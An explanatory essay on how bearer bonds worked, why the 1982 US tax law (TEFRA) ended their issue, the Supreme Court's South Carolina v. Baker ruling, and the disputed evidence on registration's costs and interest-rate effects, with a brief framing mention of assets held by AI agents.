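# The abolition of bearer bonds and bearer shares, and what it implies for assets held by AI agents

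## What is a bearer security, and why is its holder unknown?

A bearer security is a bond or share that belongs to whoever physically holds the certificate. (A bond is a tradable portion of a loan, and a share is part ownership of a company.) The issuer, meaning the government or company that sold the security, owes payments to whoever presents the certificate, and nobody keeps a list of owners. By contrast, the owner of a registered security is named in a register, and the issuer recognizes a new owner only when the register changes.

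Bearer bonds were once common. In the United States, nearly all bonds issued by states, cities and school districts were bearer bonds until a 1982 tax law made them too expensive to issue. From the 2000s, many countries also abolished or restricted bearer shares. Officials complained that they could not find out who owned bearer securities. Some crypto-assets now raise a similar problem, and AI agents (AI systems that act, for example by making payments, with little or no human approval of each step) can hold them.

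One of the fullest accounts of how bearer bonds worked comes from a lawsuit. South Carolina challenged the 1982 law, and the US Supreme Court appointed Samuel J. Roberts as special master, an official who gathers the evidence in such a case. His *Report of Special Master* (1987) explains step by step how the municipal bond market worked. The legal rules are mostly in Article 8 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that the American states have enacted with few changes.

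### One bond, on paper

Suppose a town borrows in 1980 by selling twenty-year bonds of $5,000 each, at 6 per cent interest. An underwriter, usually a bank or a group of dealers, buys the whole issue and resells it to the public. Each buyer gets a certificate with forty coupons attached, worth $150 apiece. The town never learns the buyers' names and doesn't need them.

The owner sells the bond by handing it over. The South Carolina Legislature's *South Carolina Code of Laws* (2025), which reproduces Article 8, defines a certificate in bearer form as payable to the bearer by its own terms, so the seller need not sign it or tell anyone about the sale.

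Every six months the holder cuts off a coupon and takes it to a bank. The bank forwards it to the paying agent, a financial institution that the town has hired to make its payments. The paying agent inspects the coupon and pays it from money the town has already deposited. Roberts found that banks often charged the investor $3 to $7 per coupon, which would be 2 to 5 per cent of the interest on this bond. A holder can also detach a coupon and sell it separately, so the person who cashes it need not own the bond. The local bank may well know its customer, but the paying agent deals with the local bank, the town deals with the paying agent, and no one needs to record who owns the bond.

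When the bond falls due, the certificate takes the same route. *Bank Of Am. Nat'l Trust & Sav. Ass'n v. Arthur A. Rocco* (1955), a dispute over bearer bonds of a federal agency, shows how many intermediaries can stand between the holder and the issuer. Rocco had the bonds, and a lawyer named Parnell presented them for him at a bank in Indiana, Pennsylvania, which sent them on to the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. The Reserve Bank cashed them and paid the local bank, which gave Parnell a cashier's cheque, and the money went to Rocco.

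If the certificate burns or disappears, the owner has to ask the issuer for a new one. Article 8 requires the issuer to provide it only if the owner asks before the issuer learns that an innocent buyer has the original. The owner must also post an indemnity bond, which protects the issuer if it has to pay twice.

### Thieves and innocent buyers

The law presumes that the holder of a bearer bond owns it. It also protects people who buy one from a thief. A buyer of ordinary stolen goods gets no title, and the true owner can take the goods back, but courts made an exception for money and for paper meant to pass from hand to hand much as money does.

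The U.S. Supreme Court's *Murray v. Lardner* (1864) shows how the exception worked. In February 1859 someone broke into Lardner's safe in Philadelphia and took three $1,000 railway bonds. The next day a stranger calling himself Dr Bates, of Milford, New Jersey, pledged them to a New York broker, Murray, for a $2,000 loan. Lardner's loss came to light two days later. Nobody ever found Bates, and the map of the county he had named showed no Milford. Lardner sued for his bonds and won after the judge told the jury that Murray had to prove his good faith. The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that a buyer in good faith gets good title even from a thief, and that whoever challenges the holder must prove bad faith.

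Warning dealers about stolen bonds might not help the owner recover them. In 1930 a thief took eight $1,000 Illinois bonds from a man named Graham, and three days later printed notices describing them went out to dealers throughout the country. A Chicago dealer's office that had probably received the notice forgot about it and bought the bonds three weeks later at a fair price. In 1935 the Supreme Court let the dealer keep them. Justice McReynolds wrote that negligence was not bad faith and that the statute's purpose was "the free circulation of negotiable paper". The rule is defensible because buyers who had to investigate the history of every bond would pay less for all of them, but it leaves the loss with the people whose bonds are stolen.

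Today's rule is similar. *Protected Purchaser* (2025), published by the New York State Senate, protects a buyer who gives value, has no notice of a rival claim and obtains control of the security. Bearer and registered certificates differ on the last condition. According to the official comment in the D.C. Council's version of the code, delivery alone gives control of a bearer certificate. Control of a registered certificate also requires a valid signature from the named owner or a change in the register, so possession does not protect a buyer who relies on a forged signature.

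Congress did make forgetting less of an excuse. Under the Lost and Stolen Securities Program, which FINRA, the American brokers' regulatory body, dates to 1977, banks and brokers must report stolen certificates to a central database and check it when certificates come in. According to a second comment published by the D.C. Council, an institution that skips a required check is treated as knowing what the database would have shown, and so loses the innocent buyer's protection. But the eCFR's *Requirements for reporting and inquiry*, the federal rule in force in August 2026, exempts bond transactions of $10,000 or less, certificates that arrive from another reporting institution, and all detached coupons. Graham's bonds had a face value of $8,000 and the buyer got them from another dealer, so the same purchase would be exempt from the check today for two reasons.

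### The same bond, with a name on it

Now suppose the town issues its $5,000 bond in registered form. It keeps a register of owners, or hires a transfer agent to keep one. The first buyer's name goes into the register and onto the certificate. To sell the bond, the owner signs the certificate, typically with a bank or broker guaranteeing the signature. The buyer sends it to the transfer agent, who cancels it and issues a new one in the buyer's name. The paying agent uses the register to send interest by cheque or electronic transfer, so the owner has no coupons to cut. At maturity the registered owner sends in the certificate and gets the principal.

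A thief who takes this certificate has to forge a signature and get it past the transfer agent. The owner can meanwhile demand that the issuer not register a transfer. If someone then presents the certificate, the issuer has to notify both that person and the owner, and may hold the transfer for up to thirty days while the owner seeks a court order or posts an indemnity bond. An issuer that registers a transfer on a forged signature must make good the true owner's loss. Registration therefore gives someone the power to stop a transfer and makes them liable for certain mistakes.

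The register can still be wrong about who has the economic interest. Roberts pointed out that a seller can sign a registered certificate and hand it to the buyer, and the old name stays in the books until somebody tells the transfer agent. More often the mismatch is deliberate and routine, as when a broker holds its customers' bonds in its own name. The broker is then a nominee, a person or firm that is named in the register but holds the asset for someone else. The beneficial owner is the natural person who ultimately owns or controls the asset, and there may be several nominees between that person and the register.

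Nominees became the normal arrangement because brokers could no longer keep up with delivering paper certificates to one another in the late 1960s, when the New York Stock Exchange traded around 10 million shares a day. The industry set up depositories, companies that keep everyone's certificates in a vault and record transfers in their accounts. Locking up the certificates is called immobilisation, and the entries that replace delivery are called book entries. In the strictest version, the issuer prints one "global" certificate for the whole issue and investors cannot get certificates of their own.

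Drafters revising Article 8 in the 1990s noted that American share registers listed a single name, Cede & Co., as the owner of between 60 and 80 per cent of the shares of all publicly traded companies. Cede & Co. is the nominee of the Depository Trust Company (DTC) in New York. A company that wanted to know who its investors were had to ask DTC, whose books listed some 600 banks and brokers, and then ask those banks and brokers, whose books listed their customers.

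Depositories took in bearer bonds too. In September 1985 DTC held over $99 billion of bearer municipal bonds, alongside $144 billion of registered ones, and cut the coupons itself. Holding a $20 million issue for a year cost more than $2,600 in bearer form, about $307 in registered certificates, and $4.80 in pure book-entry form. A bearer bond in the vault was still legally a bearer bond, but it no longer passed from hand to hand, and a bank or broker had an account in the customer's name. It could therefore be easier to trace than a registered bond held through a series of nominees.

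### Why honest people used the form

Bearer bonds were a nuisance to own because the holder had to store them safely, insure them, cut the coupons and pay to have them cashed. Investors liked them because they were easy to transfer and offered privacy, which many people want for lawful reasons. South Carolina and its allies also said that some older, wealthy investors liked the familiar routine.

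Roberts accepted that such people might exist but doubted that they explained much, since large institutions held most municipal bonds and had no wish to handle coupons. He thought the bearer form persisted through inertia. The governor of Illinois testified that he had not known his state's bonds were in bearer form. Some 47,000 bodies issued municipal bonds, and none was powerful enough to change market practice. Traders paid less for the few registered bonds, because these were slow to transfer in a market organised for bearer bonds, so an issuer that switched alone could expect to borrow on worse terms.

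This argument is fairly persuasive about issuers but less so about individual investors. Many issuers let holders convert their bearer bonds to registered form, but only a tiny minority did. A preference for anonymity would explain that about as well as habit would.

### Traceable and freezable

A holding is traceable if an authority can identify its owner, and freezable if some party can block it without the holder's cooperation. A register often provides both, but a holding can have either property without the other.

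The New York State Senate's *Creditor's Legal Process*, another section of Article 8, shows who can block access to a security. It covers creditors, but police and tax authorities face much the same practical problem. To reach a certificate the debtor holds, an officer must actually seize it. If there is no certificate and the issuer's register names the owner, the creditor serves legal papers on the issuer. If the security is in an account, the creditor serves them on the bank or broker that keeps the account. A court can also order the debtor to hand over a certificate, but this works only if the debtor obeys.

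Even if nobody finds a bearer bond hidden in a private safe, the paying agent can refuse to pay it. The bond is only a promise of payment, and to collect, the holder must present a coupon twice a year and the certificate at maturity, either in person or through someone else. Theft victims understood this. In a case before District Judge Will, a couple said they had immediately notified the police and all the paying agents after securities were stolen from their apartment in January 1972.

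The issuer's power to refuse payment is limited. Under ordinary commercial law, it has few defences against a buyer who paid for a genuine bond in good faith, so it cannot simply refuse to pay that buyer, although a legislature can change the law. The issuer also cannot refuse until someone presents the bond. Until then, the holder can keep it or try to sell it, though a buyer who knew the issuer would refuse to pay would offer little for it.

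Suppose the owner of a stolen bearer bond has written down its serial number. The number identifies the paper but not its holder, so the holding is untraceable while the bond stays in a drawer. It becomes partly freezable once the number is on the paying agent's list and in the stolen-securities database, because the thief can no longer safely take the bond to a bank or a careful dealer. When someone does present it, there is a person to question, but that person may be an innocent buyer with a better claim than the victim's.

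With a registered bond in a nominee's name, the sequence is reversed. An authority with a court order can have the transfer agent block the bond the same day, even if it does not know who owns it. Finding the owner takes longer. The nominee may name a client who is itself a nominee, perhaps in a country whose authorities do not answer such questions, and the inquiry can end there with the bond still frozen. Investigators may know who has a bearer bond in a safe abroad and still be unable to seize it.

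Like a bearer bond, a banknote has a serial number, and the law protects anyone who innocently accepts a stolen one. Unlike a bond, it has no coupons or maturity date. It keeps its value because other people accept it as payment, and shopkeepers do not look up serial numbers. Police can seize a note they find, and the central bank could cancel a whole series, which would affect every holder alike. But in ordinary use a note never has to return to the central bank for payment, so the bank has no opportunity to refuse a particular holder.

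## How did the 1982 US tax law end bearer bonds at home?

The *Tax Equity and Fiscal Responsibility Act of 1982* (TEFRA) stopped the sale of new bearer bonds to Americans without forbidding anyone to own one. Section 310 removed tax benefits from bearer bonds and put a new tax on many of their issuers, so issuing them in the United States was no longer financially worthwhile.

### From energy bonds to every bond

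Holders of municipal bonds, which are issued by American states, cities and school districts, usually pay no federal income tax on the interest. Congress had been attaching conditions to this exemption since the late 1960s. In 1968, for example, it restricted the exemption for industrial development bonds, which a state or city issues to raise money for a private business.

The first registration conditions came in 1980. Roberts, the special master in South Carolina's lawsuit, traced them to two laws, one covering certain energy bonds and the other covering bonds that subsidised mortgages. The staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation gave two reasons for the energy-bond rule. In some estates, somebody had removed the dead person's bearer bonds and left them off the estate tax return, and the authorities had difficulty proving who had owned them. Some people had also bought municipal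 bearer bonds with unreported income, much of it from illegal sources. The interest on these bonds was tax-free, but holding them in bearer form concealed the money used to buy them.

The staff added that Congress did not yet think it right to extend the rule to all tax-exempt bonds. Two years later, Congress had a budget problem. The tax cuts of 1981 had cut revenue by some $750 billion over about five years, and TEFRA was meant to recover roughly $215 billion of that (Briner, 1983, *Tax Equity and Fiscal Responsibility Act of 1982*). Stricter enforcement was an attractive way to raise part of the money because it left tax rates alone and because, as a lawyer who advised on bond issues said in *Bearer or Registered?* (2005), nobody was going to defend tax cheats.

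The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) told Congress that people had failed to report an estimated $29.3 billion of legally earned income in 1973 and $87.2 billion in 1981. Unreported capital gains alone had risen from $2.0 billion to $9.1 billion, and the IRS thought taxpayers were reporting only 56 per cent of their gains. Illegal activities accounted for another $6.1 billion to $9.8 billion in 1981. These figures need some care because Roberts, who reported them, also called the total the "tax gap", which normally means unpaid tax rather than hidden income. On either reading, they covered income of every kind and did not measure how much of it had gone through bearer bonds.

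In February 1982 the Treasury proposed withholding tax on interest and dividends, wider reporting of income to the IRS, and registration of all industrial development bonds, which by then made up more than half of the municipal market. It also wanted to end the tax exemption for many of the private projects these bonds financed, and state and local officials fought that proposal hardest. About fifteen of them testified to Congress, and five spoke against registration. Governor Carey of New York warned that registration would add a quarter to half a percentage point to the interest rate on each issue. Governor Bond of Missouri also opposed registration, but left it out of the summary of his main points.

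Dan Rostenkowski, chairman of the House Ways and Means Committee, proposed the wider rule. His bill, H.R. 6300, required registration of nearly all bonds lasting more than a year, whether issued by the federal government, a municipality or a company. It also expressly allowed book entries to count as registration.

John Chapoton, the Treasury's assistant secretary for tax policy, supported the bill on most points. He told the committee that registration would make reports of taxable interest more accurate and complete. He also said that criminals used bearer bonds as a medium of exchange and that other holders used them to avoid estate and gift taxes. He later testified that no state or local representative had contacted him about the proposal before he spoke.

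### A rule that passed without debate

The House committee never sent H.R. 6300 to the floor. In July 1982 the Senate Finance Committee adopted the bill's registration rule, combined it with a bill of its own and attached the result to an existing House bill, because the Constitution requires tax bills to start in the House.

The committee's main reason was that reporting and withholding could not work fairly or efficiently while issuers kept selling large amounts of long-term bearer debt. Ownership records would allow useful reports of interest payments and of sales through brokers. The committee also wrote that registration "will" make it harder to hide income and property from the income, estate and gift taxes. It was more cautious about crime, writing that the rule "may" reduce the supply of "readily negotiable substitutes for cash".

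The Senate set aside twenty hours to debate the bill and passed it on 23 July. According to Roberts, no senator mentioned registration. Negotiators from the two houses kept the rule, apparently without arguing about it. Both houses passed the final text on 19 August, again without discussing registration on the floor. President Reagan signed the act on 3 September.

Roberts suggested that the rule caused less controversy because it applied to everyone, including the federal government. Large companies also had little to lose. In *Brief for the Defendant*, the federal government's written argument in the South Carolina case, Fried, Durney and colleagues pointed out that most large companies had moved to registered bonds long before, largely to save on handling. The states had spent their effort on industrial development bonds.

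The practical difficulties became clear only after the law passed. The registration rule was due to take effect on 31 December 1982, but by late October some state and local issuers were saying they could not be ready. Congress gave municipal issuers until 30 June 1983.

### Which bonds had to change

TEFRA's penalties apply to what it calls a registration-required obligation. The definition starts with every kind of debt and then leaves out four:

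- debt issued by an individual;
- debt of a type not offered to the public;
- debt that matures within a year of issue;
- bonds sold to foreigners under safeguards against sale to Americans.

Congress allowed the Treasury to withdraw any of the last three exceptions for a type of debt that people often used to avoid tax. As of 2005, according to *Bearer or Registered?*, the Treasury had never done so.

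An issuer could not avoid the registration rule simply by finding a private buyer for an ordinary bond. Under the Treasury's regulations, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Obligations issued after December 31, 1982, required to be in registered form*, the exception for debt not offered to the public depends on whether similar debt trades publicly. In one of the regulations' examples, a municipality sells its bonds to three local banks, each of which says it is buying for investment and not for resale. The bonds still need registration because investors trade similar ones. But a note that a company gives its bank under a credit agreement is exempt.

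A bond can meet the registration requirement in two ways. In the first, the issuer or its agent records who is entitled to the principal and interest, and transfers the bond only when the owner surrenders the old certificate. In the second, the bond can be transferred only through book entries that identify the owner of each interest. For example, a bond counts as registered if a bank holds a single certificate for the whole issue and records its customers' interests as the issuer's agent. The depository system that brokers had already built could therefore satisfy the law.

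The regulations also treat a bond as bearer if its holder can convert it into bearer form at any time before it matures. This rule applies to bonds issued under contracts made since January 1987. Without it, an investor could buy a registered bond, satisfy the tax rules and ask for a bearer certificate the next day. A holder can bring a bearer bond within the rules by exchanging it for one that must stay registered until maturity.

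Congress cut off the supply of new bearer bonds but let existing ones stay in bearer form until they matured. A thirty-year municipal bond issued in June 1983 could lawfully remain a bearer bond until 2013. Older bonds whose terms let holders switch between bearer and registered form could still do so without coming under the new rule. Suppose a company had issued such bonds in 1980, due in 1986. Someone who bought one in 1983 could ask for a bearer certificate, and the next owner could change it to registered form in 1984 and back to bearer form in 1985.

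### The penalties

Section 310 required the federal government to issue its own long-term public debt in registered form. Other issuers could still issue bearer bonds, but these now came with penalties.

| Penalty | Who bears it | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| No tax deduction for the interest | Issuer | Issuers that pay US income tax, mainly companies |
| Excise tax of 1% of principal for each calendar year or part of one | Issuer | Most bearer bonds other than tax-exempt municipal ones |
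| Interest becomes taxable | Holder | Municipal bearer bonds |
| No deduction for a loss on the bond | Holder | Bonds whose issue did not incur the excise tax |
| Gains taxed as ordinary income | Holder | Bonds whose issue did not incur the excise tax |

A company normally subtracts the interest it pays from its taxable profit, so losing the deduction raises its tax bill every year. The loss does not affect a foreign company that owes no American tax, or a tax-exempt body. The excise tax still applies to many of these issuers because it depends only on the bond's principal and term. The Treasury's regulation defines the principal as the issue price if the bond was sold at a discount, and otherwise as the amount due at maturity.

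Because the excise tax is counted by calendar year, it can be surprisingly heavy on a short bond. *Bearer or Registered?* gives the example of a bond issued in December 2004 and maturing in January 2006. The bond lasts little more than a year, but the issuer owes 3 per cent because the term touches three calendar years.

The last two penalties rarely apply to an American who buys a bearer bond from an American company, because Congress lifted them wherever the issuer was liable for the excise tax. In the Treasury's example, a company sells bonds to the American public in July 1983 and gives one buyer, J, three of them in bearer form. The company owes the excise tax on those three and cannot deduct their interest, but J can still deduct a loss or treat a gain as a capital gain, which the law then taxed more lightly than ordinary income. The two penalties matter mainly for municipal bearer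 bonds, which are exempt from the excise tax, and for bonds that an issuer properly sold abroad and an American later bought. Congress also let the Treasury exempt a holder from these penalties if the holder promptly exchanged such a bond for a registered one.

The sanctions were lost tax benefits and a tax on issuers. It was still legal to hold a bearer bond, and section 310 gave officials no power to seize one because of its form. *Bearer or Registered?* attributes this approach partly to politics, because the tax committees in Congress wanted to control the legislation and the Treasury wanted to control how it was carried out.

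### What one bearer bond would have cost

Suppose an American company borrows $100 million in July 1984 by selling bearer bonds at face value to the American public. They pay 12 per cent a year and mature in July 1994. They last ten years but touch eleven calendar years, from 1984 to 1994, so the excise tax is:

1% × 11 × $100 million = $11 million

The company owes this because it issued the bonds, whatever happens to them afterwards. It also loses the deduction for $12 million of interest a year. The top corporate tax rate in 1984 was 46 per cent, so the annual cost is:

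46% × $12 million = $5.52 million

Over ten years at that rate, the lost deductions come to $55.2 million. (Congress lowered the corporate rate in 1986, so the later years would in fact have cost less.)

With registered bonds, the company's after-tax interest cost would be 6.48 per cent a year. With bearer bonds, it keeps only $89 million of the $100 million after the excise tax, cannot deduct the 12 per cent interest, and still has to repay $100 million. Its annual cost is then about 14 per cent, more than twice as much. This assumes that the tax rate stays the same and that the excise tax is not deductible.

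Some investors might have accepted less interest in return for anonymity, but on the same assumptions the company would have broken even only if the bearer bonds paid just under 5 per cent. An investor in the top personal tax bracket, then 50 per cent, could buy the registered bond at 12 per cent, pay the tax and keep 6 per cent. So even someone who hid all the bearer bond's interest from the IRS would have earned less than by buying the registered bond and paying tax. A person who mainly wanted to hide the principal, such as a drug dealer, might have accepted worse terms, but a company could hardly plan a public bond issue around such buyers.

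If a municipality issued bearer bonds, it had no federal tax deduction to lose and owed no excise tax. But its investors would have to pay tax on the interest, so they would demand a higher rate. Roberts estimated that this would raise interest costs by some 28 to 35 per cent. On a $20 million issue at 6 per cent, that would add between $336,000 and $420,000 to an annual interest bill of $1.2 million.

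The rate would rise from 6 per cent to between 7.7 and 8.1 per cent. Governor Carey had predicted that registration would add at most half a percentage point. Even if he was right, registering would have been much cheaper than paying the penalty.

Roberts found that no state or local government issued a bearer bond after the rule took effect. The common deadline probably helped, because municipalities no longer had to fear the worse terms that came with switching alone.

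### The states go to court

South Carolina went to the Supreme Court in February 1983, before the municipal deadline. The National Governors' Association joined the case on its side, and Pennsylvania and twenty-two other states filed a brief in support. The Court waited for Roberts's findings on costs and tax evasion before deciding the case in April 1988. In *South Carolina v. Baker, Secretary of the Treasury* (1988), seven justices upheld the law and one dissented.

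The states argued first that Congress had violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states or the people the powers not given to the federal government. TEFRA still let states issue taxable bearer bonds, but the federal government did not dispute that the penalty in effect required registration. Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, therefore analysed the states' argument as if Congress had banned bearer bonds outright.

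The states had to overcome a recent precedent, *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority* (1985), in which the Court held that states must generally rely on the national political process, rather than judges, for protection from federal regulation. South Carolina replied that the process had failed because Congress had relied on anecdotes about tax evasion and chosen a remedy that would not work. It argued that brokers handled most bond sales and already had to report them, and that a register did not have to name the beneficial owner.

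Brennan rejected the constitutional complaint without saying whether these criticisms were right. South Carolina had not claimed that anyone had kept it out of national politics, or that Congress had singled it out and left it powerless. In his view, the Tenth Amendment did not authorise courts to judge how well informed Congress had been. The ruling left open whether registration was a poor way to catch tax evaders.

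The governors also argued that Congress had commandeered the machinery of state government, because many legislatures had needed to amend their statutes and state officials had spent considerable effort working out how to run a registration system. Brennan answered that section 310 regulated the states' own borrowing and did not make them regulate private citizens on Congress's behalf. He added that a state must do some work to comply with any federal rule that applies to it. If having to amend a statute made such a rule unconstitutional, a state could escape almost any of them by first writing its existing practice into law.

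The second constitutional argument was about tax, and precedent favoured the states. In *Pollock v. Farmers' Loan & Trust Co.* (1895), the Court had held that the federal government could not tax the interest on state bonds. Roberts and the federal government argued that this precedent did not block the tax, because Congress had taxed only the interest on bonds that states chose not to register.

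Brennan found this suggestion "mischievous". If Congress unlawfully taxed the treasury of South Carolina alone, offering to drop the tax if the state reorganised its government would not make it lawful. Likewise, if the Constitution protected state bond interest from tax, Congress could not threaten to tax it to make states issue registered bonds. The majority therefore had to decide whether *Pollock* was still good law.

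The Court overruled *Pollock*, which rested on the idea that a tax on income from a contract with a government is really a tax on that government, because the other party will charge more to cover it. The Court had once applied the same idea to public employees' salaries and to sales to public bodies, but it began abandoning those uses in the late 1930s. In 1941 it even let a state tax a building contractor whose agreement passed the whole cost on to the federal government. Bond interest was the last major category still protected, and Brennan thought this was only because Congress had always exempted it by statute, so the Court had had no occasion to rule on it.

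Under the modern rule, one government may tax people who do business with another so long as it does not discriminate against that government or those who deal with it. TEFRA passed this test because the tax fell on bondholders, and Congress had put comparable pressure on companies and required the federal government to register its own bonds. Brennan agreed that Congress had meant section 310 only to regulate, not to raise money, but this did not make it invalid because Congress could have banned the states' bearer bonds directly.

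Two of the justices who voted to uphold the law thought the majority had said more than it needed to about the Tenth Amendment. Chief Justice Rehnquist would have rejected the Tenth Amendment argument simply because Roberts had found that registration barely changed how states borrowed. Justice Scalia objected that *Garcia* had not made the political process the states' only protection.

Justice O'Connor dissented alone. She agreed with the majority that Congress could not use an unconstitutional tax to reach a permissible goal, but she would have kept *Pollock* and struck the provision down. States and localities had issued $102 billion of new bonds in 1984, much of it for projects such as schools, roads and utilities. If Congress could tax the interest, their borrowing costs might rise by about a third. She said the majority had not considered how heavily the tax would burden government,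 as the older cases that narrowed the immunity had done.

The increase O'Connor described would result from taxing municipal interest generally. Under TEFRA, states could avoid that increase by registering their bonds, and all of them did. O'Connor accepted that Congress had taken a milder step but feared what might come next, and quoted the legal scholar Laurence Tribe's warning about "the tyranny of small decisions".

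Brennan replied that the ban on discrimination was a safeguard. A Congress that wanted to ruin the states by taxing their bond interest would have to impose the same tax on everyone else's bonds, and so on its own voters. This gives states some protection against a punitive tax, but less help if they have come to depend on borrowing more cheaply than companies do. An even-handed tax would remove that advantage, and after 1988 Congress was free to impose one.

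## What did registration cost, and did it reduce tax evasion?

The Supreme Court upheld the registration rule without deciding whether it did any good. Roberts had heard evidence on that question for three weeks in November 1985 and January 1986, after states and cities had been selling registered bonds for about two and a half years. The states tried to show that registration was expensive and did little to catch tax evaders, and the Treasury tried to show the opposite. Both sides hired economists, who spent much of their effort finding mistakes in each other's work.

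### Setting up the registers and running them

Some states had to change their laws, including New Jersey, which amended 47 statutes, and Kansas, which amended 86. Michigan had required an authentic signature on every certificate, which became impractical once every sale called for a new certificate. In New Jersey, the work took much of the time of eleven temporary employees and hundreds of hours of overtime. Michigan also faced a problem that bearer bonds could not have caused when someone used its freedom of information law to request the names of all its registered bondholders.

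Nobody at the trial estimated the total cost to the country. Roberts called the costs "neither trivial nor extraordinary". The states' own witnesses told him that the states had not borrowed less or had trouble raising money.

The two sides agreed on a joint study of the cost of issuing and servicing the bonds. The Government Finance Research Center collected figures from 39 issuers and 87 transfer agents. The National Governors' Association had hired Herman Leonard of Harvard, and the Treasury had hired Donald Puglisi of the University of Delaware. The two analysed the figures together and found no statistically significant difference between registered and bearer bonds in the cost of bringing an issue to market. Each registered certificate cost less to print, but issuers tended to print more of them.

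The costs differed afterwards. With bearer bonds, the issuer paid its paying agent to handle coupons and repay the principal. With registered bonds, the transfer agent usually charged a minimum annual fee, sometimes plus a charge based on how often the bonds changed hands. The minimum fee was relatively high for a small issue but hardly noticeable for a large one. The last column of the table shows the study's figures converted to a yearly cost for the whole issue.

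| Size of issue | Cheaper form | Difference per $1 million over 20 years | Difference for the whole issue per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $575,000 | Bearer | $6,500 | about $187 |
| $1 million | Bearer | $3,300 | $165 |
| $15–18 million | About equal | – | – |
| $25 million | Registered | about $300 | about $375 |
| $100 million | Registered | about $500 | about $2,500 |

So a small school district might pay an extra $165 to $190 a year. Even this may be too high, because small issues tend to mature in less than the twenty years the study assumed. The Treasury thought the study might overstate the burden on issues of up to $1 million by as much as half.

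The states pointed out that issues of $10 million or less made up 76 per cent of all new issues in 1983. The Treasury replied that issues of $10 million or more accounted for 83 per cent of the money. Both were right, because registration made most issues slightly more expensive to run, but most of the money was in issues for which it made little difference or reduced the cost.

Bearer bonds had one other small advantage for issuers. Holders were slower to collect their interest, so the money stayed longer with the paying agent, where it could earn interest. On a $10 million issue paying 10 per cent, this was worth an extra $1,200 to $3,500 over twenty years. But about 80 per cent of the issuers in the study said they received none of it.

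These sums are small compared with the interest on the bonds. If investors demanded an extra tenth of a percentage point to hold a registered bond, a town borrowing $1 million would pay another $1,000 a year in interest, about six times the extra fees. The states' argument about cost therefore depended mainly on whether registration had raised interest rates.

### Did investors demand more interest?

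South Carolina's original complaint put the penalty for registration at 25 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). By the trial, the states were claiming 5 to 15. A penalty of that size would have cost between $51 million and $153 million a year on the $102 billion of municipal bonds issued in 1984. In its objections to Roberts's report, the National Governors' Association (1987) put the cost at $100 million per basis point for each year that TEFRA was in force. One basis point on $102 billion is about $10 million a year, so the association's figure makes sense only if it counts about ten years of interest on the bonds.

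The officials who believed in the penalty had little evidence for it. Grady Patterson, South Carolina's treasurer, testified that it was as high as 25 basis points, but he relied only on conversations with market participants he could not name. New Jersey's treasurer also thought there was a penalty but could not say how large. His assistant treasurer had written to him in February 1985 that investors attached no special value to bearer bonds.

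Richard Tauber of Morgan Guaranty, a witness for the states, asked his bank's traders about the yield gap between registered and bearer bonds. He reported that it was 20 to 25 basis points in July 1983, when the registration rule took effect for municipalities, and no more than 5 in January 1986, when it was still shrinking. He thought investors were at first unsure how to value registered bonds and what they would fetch on resale.

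Three witnesses from bond firms testified for the Treasury that no gap remained. One of them, Ronald Readmond of Alex Brown & Sons, said some Florida issues might be an exception, but nobody asked him why. He and another of the three said that traders no longer asked which form a bond was in.

The states replied that traders were badly placed to judge. A trader seldom sees two bonds that are identical except in form, and can easily miss a gap of 5 to 15 basis points in a market that can move by 10 to 20 in a day. Roberts accepted that this weakened the traders' evidence somewhat, but he thought that traders who misread their customers' preferences would soon be out of business, and that the traders themselves would be helping to impose any penalty that existed. His reasoning is a good answer to a claim of 25 basis points, but it is less convincing against a gap of three or four, which Tauber's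 evidence would also have allowed.

### Why the statistics did not settle it

The ideal test would have compared new bearer and registered bonds that were otherwise identical and sold at the same time. This was impossible because no municipality issued bearer bonds after the deadline.

Leonard and a Harvard colleague, John Meyer, therefore looked at the resale market for state bonds, where old bearer bonds still traded alongside registered ones. They took 65 pairs of bonds from dealers' price lists on three dates in 1983 and 1985. They tried to match each pair for credit risk, then adjusted for differences in maturity and in the interest rates the bonds paid. The method they trusted most gave gaps of 28, 12 and 13 basis points in favour of bearer bonds.

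But Leonard and Meyer had misunderstood the tax treatment of bonds bought for more than their face value, and correcting this halved both 1985 gaps, to 6 basis points each. Neither gap was then statistically significant on the more refined of their two tests, though one was still significant on the cruder test.

The 1983 gap hardly changed, but five of the 16 pairs used to calculate it included a registered bond that the issuer could repay early, which affects a bond's price. Leonard and Meyer had once removed those pairs, and the gap fell to 21. They later put them back, and Roberts could not find out why.

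The Treasury's experts also found that some bonds were probably in the wrong category and that more of them allowed early repayment. Eleven of the registered bonds dated from before TEFRA and so sold at a discount anyway. Only 39 of the 65 pairs were unaffected by these objections, and neither side recalculated the results using only those 39.

Leonard and Meyer had also used asking prices rather than sale prices. In two cases, offers of essentially the same bond differed by 75 and 22 basis points. Such data could hardly be used to measure a gap of 6 basis points reliably.

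The Treasury's own study of the resale market was worse. Its experts let an outside firm choose the pairs of bonds and apparently did not check them until the states' experts found mistakes. For example, the firm had paired some insured bonds that had the highest credit rating with uninsured bonds rated much lower. After removing the errors they had found, the states' experts calculated that the Treasury's data showed a statistically significant gap of 8.5 basis points in favour of bearer bonds. The Treasury then abandoned the study.

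The National Governors' Association argued that the Treasury had dropped the study only because it disliked the corrected answer. At the start of the trial, the Treasury's lawyer had promised that the government's evidence would show "unequivocally" that there was no penalty. The association may have been right about the motive, but Roberts refused to rely on the study, which had other faults that nobody had repaired. The interest rates on paired bonds could differ by as much as 2.5 percentage points, and the bonds could have traded up to five days apart.

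The Treasury placed most weight on a much larger comparison of new issues. Puglisi and Ingram Olkin, a statistician at Stanford, examined 4,220 bearer issues sold between January 1981 and June 1983, and 2,377 registered issues sold between July 1983 and April 1985. They used regression, a statistical method for estimating how an outcome depends on several factors at once. Here the outcome was the issuer's interest cost, and the factors included its credit rating, the maturity of the bonds and the general level of interest rates. In simplified form, they estimated two equations:

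Bearer issues, before July 1983: cost = a₁ + b₁ × (features of the issue)

Registered issues, from July 1983: cost = a₂ + b₂ × (features of the issue)

They then put the same features into both equations and attributed any difference in predicted cost to the form of the bond. Registered bonds were predicted to be cheaper for almost the whole range of actual issues.

But all the bearer issues came from the earlier period and all the registered issues from the later one. Suppose investors wanted an extra 1 percentage point from borrowers with weak credit in 1982, but only 0.8 of a point in 1984. A town with weak credit would have paid 20 basis points less in 1984 whatever form its bonds took. That is more than the largest gap the states claimed, and under the Treasury's method, all of it would have counted as an effect of registration.

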